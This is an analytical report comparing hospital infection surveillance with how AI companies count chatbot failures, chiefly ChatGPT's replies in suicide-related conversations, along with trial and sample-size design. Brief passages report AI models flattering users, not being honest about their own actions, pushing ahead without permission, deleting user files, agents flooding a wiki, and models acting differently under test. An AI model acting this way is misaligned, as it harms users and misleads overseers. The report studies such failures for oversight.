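That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is roughly 1.2 million people. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

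The company's case definitions are detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. They describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and what good and bad replies look like. An automated system flags conversations, and because the signs are so rare, it has to tolerate false alarms to find a useful share of them. Suppose that 500 of every million messages contain such signs, and that a detector finds 90% of these but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other messages. It will flag

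450 + 1,000 = 1,450 messages,

most of them false alarms. If an engineer then halves the false alarms, the detector will flag only 950. Anyone who relied on the raw count would see a fall of a third, although users were just as distressed as before. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly and that later figures may not be comparable.

Detectors also miss cases. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, acknowledges that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because the detector rated the content as less serious than it was. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that human review cannot make up for these misses because a tiny team cannot keep up with millions of messages.

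Language models grade the replies in OpenAI's standard safety tests. Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 replies on suicide, other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, which is less impressive than it sounds. If each clinician approved 70% of replies at random, two of them would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). With actual agreement of 74%, Cohen's kappa would be

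(0.74 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.38,

well short of 1. Such disagreement makes any absolute failure rate uncertain, but it does less damage to a comparison between two models if clinicians judge both by the same standards.

### Undesired replies by model version

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, on 3 October 2025 and measured the change in three ways. An undesired reply is one that does not fully comply with the taxonomy, which covers much more than encouraging self-harm.

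| Measure | Earlier model | Undesired before | Undesired after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5, August version | not given | not given | 65% |
| Automated test, over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5, August version | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 630 replies | GPT-4o, the previous default | not given | not given | 52% |

OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and says that error rates on them are not representative of average ChatGPT traffic.

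### OpenAI's later figures

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, from November 2025, includes early "online measurements" of replies in real use. It contrasts these with offline tests, which typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models. OpenAI also added tests on emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release checks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, from August 2026, reports mental health tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, which account for the vast majority of use.

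Other publications are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. The company says safe replies improved by 50% in internal tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it gives neither the starting rate nor the final one. If this is a relative increase, the safe share could have risen from 40% to 60%, which would cut failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three-quarters.

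OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults choose someone the company may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk.

### An estimate for American users

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate how many American conversations about suicide or self-harm, on any chatbot, included an undesired reply. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the 18% who are American, and scaled up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. For January 2024 this gives

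140 million × 18% ÷ 75% ≈ 34 million weekly users.

If 0.15% of users had a conversation about suicide each week, there were about 50,000 such conversations a week. By December 2025, the estimated number of users had grown to 243 million. The monthly estimates add up to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues then assumed that 60% of these conversations had an undesired reply through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The table applies those shares to each part of 2025, assuming for simplicity that the number of users grew steadily. Its totals for 2025 are close to the paper's rounded figures of 12 million and 4 million.

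| Period | Conversations | Undesired share | Conversations with an undesired reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | 12.3 million | 33% | 4.1 million |

The share of conversations with undesired replies therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, while their total number rose by about two-thirds, or 1.6 million. Journalists would miss this increase if they saw only the share, and would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous if they saw only the total.

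The annual total also doesn't show that the trend reversed during 2025. On the same assumptions, undesired replies peaked at about 640,000 in July and fell to about 130,000 in December, roughly the same as in January 2024, when there were far fewer users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

### The four trajectories

The framework labels a type of failure by whether exposure is growing and whether failures per exposure are becoming more common.

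| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate rising | Escalating: needs an urgent response | Concentrating: needs protection for those still exposed |
| Failure rate falling | Mitigating: needs continued monitoring | Receding: may need nothing more |

The model labels chatbot replies about suicide "mitigating", but with a weight of only 58.6%. It gives 9.8% to "escalating" and the remaining 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

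The weights come from a simulation. Mengesha and colleagues judged that each estimate of undesired replies could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5. The estimated 4 million undesired replies in 2025, for example, could be anywhere from 2 to 8 million. The simulation repeatedly draws all four quantities at random from such ranges and calculates whether the failure rate rose, fell or stayed flat, with changes of less than about 5% counted as flat.

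A recalculation with the rounded figures shows how the model arrives at its answer. Exposure rises in almost every draw. The failure rate falls in about 82.3% of draws, rises in 13.5% and is flat in the rest. The model then makes a deduction for contrary evidence by subtracting the smaller share from the larger:

82.3% − 13.5% = 68.8%.

The named trajectories share only this much weight, in proportion to their draws. "Mitigating" gets 82.3 ÷ (82.3 + 13.5), or about 86%, of it, which is about 59% of the total and close to the published 58.6%. That figure is therefore not the probability that the failure rate fell, which is more than 80% in the same model.

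The simulation probably overstates some of the uncertainty because it draws the four quantities independently. An error in the 0.15%, for instance, would affect both years and all four estimates in the same way, so it would cancel out of the comparison. In about one draw in ten, drawing independently also produces an impossible result, with more conversations containing undesired replies in 2024 than conversations about suicide.

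### Assumptions behind the estimate

The greater uncertainty is in the inputs, and the simulation cannot correct for a systematic error in them. The estimate assumes that:

- users of other chatbots raise suicide as often as ChatGPT's users do, and get undesired replies as often
- the 0.15% from 2025 also applied in 2024, when OpenAI was not searching for such conversations
- each of these users has one relevant conversation a week
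- people use the default model
- results from deliberately difficult tests apply to ordinary conversations.

The assumption about other chatbots matters more as ChatGPT's share of traffic falls. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Companion chatbots, which play a character and tend to agree with the user, are popular with teenagers and may fail more often.

Because the 0.15% share is constant, the threefold rise in conversations comes only from growth in users. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots, the true rise was larger.

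The assumed shares of undesired replies are the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI published some results only as charts or relative changes, and none for models before GPT-4o. The assumed 20% and 8% are close to the automated test's 23% and 9%, so the estimate probably exaggerates how often ordinary conversations get undesired replies. The comparison between years would still be valid if the exaggeration were the same for every model.

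The clinicians' ratings suggest a smaller improvement. The clinicians found 52% fewer undesired replies than with GPT-4o, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction. If GPT-4o's share was 60%, their result implies about 29% for the October model. If we also cautiously assume that the August model was no better than GPT-4o, the undesired share for 2025 would be about 49%, and the total would have risen to 6 million. The label would still be "mitigating", but a fall from 60% to 49% is much less reassuring.

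### Whether measurement caused the improvement

OpenAI describes its work as a cycle of defining the problem, measuring it, checking the definitions with experts, changing the model and measuring again, though the steps did not happen in quite this order. The cycle closely resembles the five links of infection surveillance, except that the company needs no separate step to persuade thousands of staff.

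1. In March 2025 users sent OpenAI's leaders puzzling emails about intense conversations with ChatGPT.
2. In June the head of safety systems told colleagues about work to protect vulnerable users.
3. In August GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company.
4. After GPT-5's release, the safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations.
5. In October OpenAI updated the model and published its measurements.

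The emails and the lawsuit were more like incident reports than surveillance, and they came before the published count. OpenAI cannot have learned of the problem through measurement, but it may have used measurement to guide the October update.

Much of the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 could be explained by newer models being better in general. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with Stanford researchers and found that the chatbots had recently improved at handling explicit content about suicide and self-harm. Improvement across companies weakens the case for crediting OpenAI's own programme, although the other companies may also have been measuring their chatbots' replies.

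General progress explains less of the change between August and October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the two versions on a range of difficult tests, and the table converts some of the scores into failure rates.

| Test category | August | October | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergencies (new test) | 72.7% | 7.4% | −90% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 49.3% | 2.4% | −95% |
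| Self-harm: intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | −47% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | −44% |
| Exploitative sexual content | 21.5% | 9.0% | −58% |
| Personal data | 12.4% | 9.2% | −26% |
| Threatening harassment | 34.7% | 29.4% | −15% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | +12% |

Accuracy on a test of factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, so the October model was not better at everything. Failures on self-harm fell by more than failures in most other categories, which suggests that targeted work helped. But they fell by less than failures on exploitative sexual content, so some of the gain may come from broader safety training.

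Another explanation is that the tests resemble the training. OpenAI uses the same taxonomies to train the model and to score it, and clinicians from the same network wrote ideal replies and rated the model's replies. The company also built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A different model would probably do better on those cases even if it were no safer overall, just as hospital units picked for a bad quarter tend to improve without any intervention.

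Real conversations provide a partial check on the test results, and they avoid the problem of models behaving differently when they detect a test. For mental health emergencies, failures fell by about 90% on the new test but by 65% in real use. For self-harm, they fell by 61% on the test and 65% in real use. The self-harm improvement is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the test conversations, though the real-use figure depends on OpenAI's definition of a good reply.

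Lawsuits and press coverage probably also contributed to the better replies. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced a 120-day programme of changes a week after the first wrongful-death suit. It had begun sending some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently. By November the company faced five such suits. Public pressure could have improved replies even if OpenAI had counted nothing, but it could also have been the reason OpenAI started counting. In that case pressure and measurement both contributed, and comparing August with October cannot separate their effects.

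An episode from April 2025 is better evidence that measurements influence what OpenAI releases. The company tried several versions of GPT-4o on some of its users, who preferred one version's answers and came back more often when they had it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version was too eager to flatter. OpenAI had no test for flattery at the time, and it released the version despite the warning because it had done well on the things the company measured. OpenAI withdrew it within days, after users complained.

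Pressure to increase use has continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A published count of bad replies might give safety staff a figure to weigh against that goal.

OpenAI could test the effect of a safety update with a stepped-wedge rollout, comparing undesired replies between users who have the update and those still waiting for it. The company already runs similar experiments on user preferences.

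### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers agree that GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns over long conversations. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that it performed significantly better in simulated crises. OpenAI's figures are therefore unlikely to reflect only its own way of grading.

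Later results are less favourable. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers while facing a string of lawsuits over harm to young people or their deaths, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT shortly before the launch and repeated the same prompts afterwards, using more than 4,000 in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that after the launch ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than one in four cases where it should have, and that some protections had become worse.

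The repeated prompts make this comparison more careful than most, but it has no control group. OpenAI also released new versions of its GPT-5.6 models that August, so the new mode may not have caused the changes. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial control.

The institute and OpenAI disagree most about alerts to parents. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the overall result in its title. More than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alerts, even when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most tests had probably ended too early. The institute answered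 that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

OpenAI has the data to settle this dispute. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) describes figures the company published on the day of the assessment, including that fewer than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for more than three hours without a break. These figures measure exposure, but parents also need to know how often an alert fails to arrive. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* had asked for that figure in August. OpenAI has promised to include tests for under-18s in its system cards, but a test cannot show how many alerts failed to go out in real use. Estimating that would require reviewing a random sample of teenagers' conversations, including those the detector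 did not flag, much as auditors search hospital records for unreported infections. Teenagers may reasonably object to strangers reading their messages, so the review would need strict limits on who sees them.

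## How failures are detected and corrected in hospitals and in AI systems

Hospitals and AI companies find and correct failures in different ways. The table compares the main cases.

| | Case definition | What reveals a failure | Who holds exposure data | When the count arrives | Who counts | Who can change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central-line infections | National, with occasional revisions | Positive blood culture | Hospital | Monthly in Michigan's programme | Hospital's infection-control staff | Ward staff |
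| Hand hygiene | WHO's five moments | Observer on the ward | Observer, for the sessions watched | Within minutes to three months | Hospital's auditors | Every member of staff |
| Robotaxi collisions in California | Set by the state | The collision itself | Company, which reports mileage | Within 10 days, but mileage yearly | Company | Company |
| Chatbot replies about suicide | Written by the company | Automated detector | Company | When the company decides to publish | Company | Company |
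| Repeated model tests | Written by the developer | Scoring of test transcripts | Developer | Usually with the model's release | Developer | Developer |
| Incidents under AI laws | Set by law, applied by the developer | Developer becomes aware | Developer | Usually within 15 days | Developer | Developer |
| News-based databases | Differs between databases | News story | Usually nobody | From a day to many months | Editors or software | Depends on the system |

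In several of the AI cases, a single company defines the failure, runs the detector, knows the exposure and can correct the fault. It can do all of this without persuading anyone outside the company, and it can change how it counts failures without outsiders noticing.

### Definitions that change during the count

Hospital definitions are more stable than most AI definitions, but they have changed too. The American definition of a catheter-associated urinary infection narrowed in 2009 to exclude patients with bacteria in their urine but no symptoms, and again in 2015 to exclude fungi and low bacterial counts. *Catheter-associated urinary tract infections (CAUTIs) and non-CAUTI hospital-onset urinary tract infections* reports that these changes appear to be the main reason recorded rates fell. The rate of positive urine cultures does not seem to have changed.

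When a definition changes, researchers can still make figures from before and after the change comparable if they have the original data. *Dropping the urine culture* recalculated a hospital's 2014 infections under the 2015 definition. *Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates*, a study of Medicare's payment schemes, applied the same rule to every year, including only infections with high bacterial counts. An AI company could similarly keep a sample of old conversations and grade them again whenever it revises its criteria. Readers could then see how much of a fall in bad replies came from the new criteria.

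A surveillance definition can be inaccurate and still give a reliable trend if it misses and wrongly adds the same proportions of cases every year. *A comparison of National Healthcare Safety Network surveillance definitions to physician review* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examined 147 bloodstream infections at one American hospital. Doctors attributed 70 of them to central lines, while 63 met CDC's definition. The definition missed 20 of the doctors' 70 cases and included 13 others, so its total was only 10% lower even though the two methods disagreed about 33 cases.

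AI incident databases often lack a stable unit to count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used a language model to estimate how many harmful chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm the entries in the AI Incident Database described. The estimate was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that summarised large numbers of cases, one based on OpenAI's figures.

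### Failures that come to light

A hospital finds a bloodstream infection only if someone takes a blood culture. *Variations in catheter-related bloodstream infections rates based on local practices* compares three Belgian intensive care units that reported 2.95, 1.13 and 1.26 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. The unit with the lowest rate also sent the fewest samples to the laboratory. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (2013) describes the same problem with blood clots after surgery. Clinicians who order more scans find more clots, which makes their hospital look worse.

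Some AI failures are much easier to notice than others. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes a failure that users could hardly miss. Even so, the monitor depended on a news article, which software then classified as an incident.

Other failures leave traces only in places where few people look. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the day after the report that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

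Less than two weeks later, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing such behaviour and published six more reports, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The company's monthly count of published incidents would jump in September 2026 because of the new disclosure policy, so the jump could not show whether the models were behaving worse.

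Better detection can also hide an improvement. Suppose that a chatbot gives 300 harmful replies in one month and its developer detects 40% of them. The developer then corrects part of the problem, so the true number falls by a third to 200, and over the same period it improves its detector so that it finds 60%. The observed counts are

300 × 40% = 120 before and 200 × 60% = 120 after.

Managers who saw only the number of detected failures would conclude that the correction had not worked. To interpret that number, they need to know what share of failures the detector finds in each period.

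### What automated review misses

A developer can run a detector over every conversation and still miss some failures. *Electronically assisted surveillance systems of healthcare-associated infections*, a systematic review, found that automated systems detected between 32% and 100% of bloodstream infections, depending on the study.

Detectors also miss some failures no matter how much computing power they have. The Swiss infection algorithm starts from positive blood cultures, so it misses any infection that a doctor suspects but no culture confirms. Similarly, a chatbot company that searches only for signs of suicidal intent will miss replies that encourage a user's delusions, however many messages it scans.

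The best way to find out what a detector misses is to have people check a random sample without seeing the detector's results. Catho, Toko and colleagues (2026) did this for the Swiss algorithm in *First results of a national deployment*. Specialists classified 407 positive blood cultures chosen regardless of how the algorithm had classified them, and another 174 that it had classified as central-line infections. Catho and colleagues also warn that such systems need regular checks and updates, because changes in definitions, coding or local working practices can substantially affect their performance.

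A check of this size worked because the researchers expected about one positive culture in ten to be a central-line infection. Chatbot failures may be much rarer. If 10 conversations in 10,000 contain a failure and the detector finds six of them, about 4 in 10,000 of the remaining conversations contain a missed failure. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these at random would find no failures about two times out of three. Reviewers could save effort by reading more of the conversations that the detector almost flagged. They would still need a purely random sample, since the detector may have given its worst mistakes very low scores.

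### Rival measures of exposure in AI-assisted care

Robotaxi collisions have an obvious denominator in miles, but for many AI systems nobody has agreed on what to divide by. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers AI in healthcare the hardest example and gives three plausible measures of exposure:

- every output the AI system produces, whether or not a clinician sees it
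- every clinical decision in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds
- every patient encounter in which an AI system is active

A hypothetical hospital records 30 harmful events involving AI in a year. It uses AI in 10,000 patient encounters that year. In those encounters, clinicians make 50,000 decisions with AI advice and the software produces 3 million outputs, many of them risk scores calculated in the background.

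| Measure of exposure | Number | Harmful events per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 3,000,000 | 0.1 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 50,000 | 6 |
| Patient encounters with AI | 10,000 | 30 |

If the supplier then sets the software to recalculate each risk score twice as often, the number of outputs could double to 6 million. The rate per output would halve to 0.05, even though the same number of patients came to harm. A supplier would therefore have good reason to prefer the rate per output. The rate per encounter would not change, but it would count a patient for whom AI only scheduled a scan the same as one whose diagnosis depended on AI.

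Decisions are probably the most useful measure for hospitals, because a clinician's decision is where AI advice affects care. Most electronic records do not log these decisions separately, though Santoro thinks better logging could solve this. Even then, a rate of harm per AI-assisted decision would not show that the AI caused the harm, because some of those patients would have been harmed without it. Researchers would need to compare assisted with unassisted care.

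Santoro also wants the figures broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway. An overall rate could fall while the rate for one group of patients rises, and a hospital that recorded only the total number of decisions would miss this.

When there are competing ways to measure a problem, hospitals sometimes publish more than one. The researchers who recalculated the 2014 urinary infections reported them both per catheter-day and per patient-day, so that a change in catheter use could not distort the result unnoticed. AI companies and hospitals could do the same. But for deepfakes, no company or regulator has a direct count of exposure. Abraham and colleagues had to estimate it from the number of users who had bookmarked the main deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, which measures the tools' popularity better than their use.

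### One change for every copy of a model

A hospital has to keep persuading its staff to clean their hands, whereas a developer can correct every copy of a model at once. A bad update also affects every copy at once, as happened in April 2025 when OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

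OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the problem. One was training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release checks and promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a release.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a release partly for that reason. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but worse in two other respects: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI detected these faults before they reached users, unlike the 2025 fault, which it had not measured. Two episodes 17 months apart cannot prove that measurement made the difference,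 because outside pressure on OpenAI had also grown. But they illustrate how measurement can catch a fault before anyone is exposed to it, which infection surveillance cannot do for the patients it counts.

The cancelled model also shows why an old failure rate may not apply to a new version. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's behaviour in its first year, about one every ten weeks. At that pace, a developer would release about seven versions in the 18 months over which Michigan's hospitals reported their two-thirds fall in infections. Each version can improve on one type of failure and get worse on another, so the developer has to measure every type again.

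Late counts are a particular problem when models change this often. In the AI Incident Database, self-driving car incidents had an average reporting delay of 170 days, according to Abraham and colleagues. A few very late reports may account for much of this average, and the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was only one day. But a developer that learned of a chatbot fault after 170 days would probably have replaced the model at least once.

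People also start using the same model for new purposes. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had seen less of a year earlier. A failure rate based mainly on homework and programming questions would have been a poor guide to the model's safety in these conversations. A hospital's patients change too, but CDC can adjust for at least some of the differences because it has decades of experience with what makes an infection more likely.

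Some AI systems have no owner who could correct every copy. Users have copied deepfake tools thousands of times, and no company or regulator can recall those copies. Abraham and colleagues found that the estimated risk fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but not after later international declarations and laws. The evidence is observational, but it makes sense that a platform can limit the spread of deepfakes even if it cannot change the tools. An organisation that builds a service on another company's model is in a similar position. It can change the model's instructions, add filters or withdraw the service, but it usually has to wait for the developer to correct the model.

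### How many conversations a comparison needs

Large AI companies can study much rarer failures than a hospital can, although even they need a lot of data. Suppose that a developer wants to know whether a change has reduced failures from 10 to 8 per 10,000 conversations. It assigns conversations at random to the old and new versions, which form the two arms of the experiment. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction of this size (80% power), and a 5% risk of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none. With failure rates *p*₁ = 0.0010 and *p*₂ = 0.0008, each arm needs

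(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.84 × 0.0017984 ÷ 0.00000004 ≈ 352,000 conversations.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With 352,000 conversations in each arm, the developer would expect about 352 failures with the old version and 282 with the new one. If the detector became a quarter more sensitive in the new version's arm, it would hide the entire difference of 70 failures.

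The calculation assumes conversations are independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If each user has *m* conversations and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.45, and each arm needs about 510,000 conversations.

An imperfect detector further increases the number of conversations needed. If it finds only 60% of failures in both arms, the observed rates are 6 and 4.8 per 10,000, and each arm needs about 588,000 conversations even without clustering. OpenAI could collect that many within weeks for some problems, but a small company with a customer chatbot might never do so.

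### A fair test of feedback

These calculations apply to testing a new version of a model. Testing whether feedback makes failures rarer is harder because feedback goes to teams or organisations, so researchers have to randomise those. Nobody has published such a trial in the AI cases compared here, but researchers have done something similar with spam.

*Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* describes an experiment with 1,262 firms in six Asian countries and regions. Researchers emailed half of the firms their security rankings compared with their peers and posted the rankings on a public website. The other half received nothing. Outgoing spam fell significantly among firms that received their rankings, but the reduction in their hosting of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, was only marginally significant. *How Would Information Disclosure Influence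 Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) reports an American experiment in which feedback combined with publicity reduced spam among organisations that had originally sent a lot of it.

These results are more encouraging than most of the American evidence on publishing hospital infection data, possibly because many firms did not know their computers were sending spam, whereas hospitals already knew about their infections. Outsiders also did the counting, so firms had little room to improve their figures without sending less spam. Andrew Whinston, one of the American researchers, proposes in McCombs School of Business' *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity* that the government set up an independent body to do such monitoring permanently.

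A trial for AI could take organisations that run chatbots, or product teams within a large company, and introduce feedback to them in random order, as in a stepped-wedge trial. It could work like this:

1. Before the trial, the researchers define one common failure and choose a detector and a measure of exposure. They do not change any of these until the trial ends.
2. The detector runs on every participant's conversations from the start, but participants see no results until their turn comes.
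3. Each participant then receives its failure rate every month, along with the rate of the best performers, examples of its failures and specific advice on correcting them. Cochrane's review links most of these features to larger effects.
4. Outside reviewers regularly grade a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations without knowing who has started to receive feedback.
5. The researchers compare participants that receive feedback with those still waiting in the same month, so that a new model released to everyone does not look like an effect of feedback.

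The outside sample is essential even though the detector stays the same. Participants might learn which phrases trigger the detector and train their chatbots to avoid them, and users might start to express distress in new ways. In either case, the share of failures the detector finds would fall. The reviewers' grades would show this drop if the sample were large enough.

Recruiting enough organisations could be harder than collecting enough conversations. Suppose that failure rates vary between organisations with a standard deviation of half the average, and that each organisation contributes 100,000 conversations. A simple trial that gave feedback to half the organisations would need about 85 in each arm to detect the same fall from 10 to 8 per 10,000. Even with unlimited conversations from each organisation, it would need about 82. Comparing each organisation with its own past, as a stepped-wedge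 trial also does, could reduce this number considerably if failure rates are stable over time.

Contamination between trial groups would be harder to avoid than in hospitals. If one team's feedback leads the developer to retrain a model that every team uses, the teams still waiting for feedback will improve at the same time and the trial will show no effect. The trial would therefore mainly test changes that participants make themselves, such as new instructions, filters or routes to human help. Testing how feedback affects developers would require randomising developers, and there are too few large ones.

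Participants might also behave differently because they know researchers are watching. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) suggests that researchers may want to conceal an experiment, but a trial that needs access to private conversations could hardly be secret. Such a trial could measure the effect of feedback on organisations that know they are being observed, which might be smaller than the effect on organisations that had never thought about the problem.

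Researchers also could not ethically withhold every result from the waiting group. If the detector found a user in immediate danger, someone would have to act at once, and researchers would have to report any serious fault immediately to the organisation responsible. These warnings would make the two groups more alike, so the trial would suit frequent failures of moderate severity, such as omitting a crisis line from a reply or inventing a refund policy.

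Such a trial could not test whether feedback prevents rare catastrophic failures. If it covered 3 million conversations without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a million at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a week would have about 1,000 catastrophes a week. A lower rate of common failures would not show that catastrophic ones had become rarer too, because a filter that catches bad refund advice may do nothing to stop an agent from attacking a computer network. Deliberate misuse would also be difficult to include, because researchers would not know how often attackers try, and a detector built for ordinary mistakes may not recognise the attempts.
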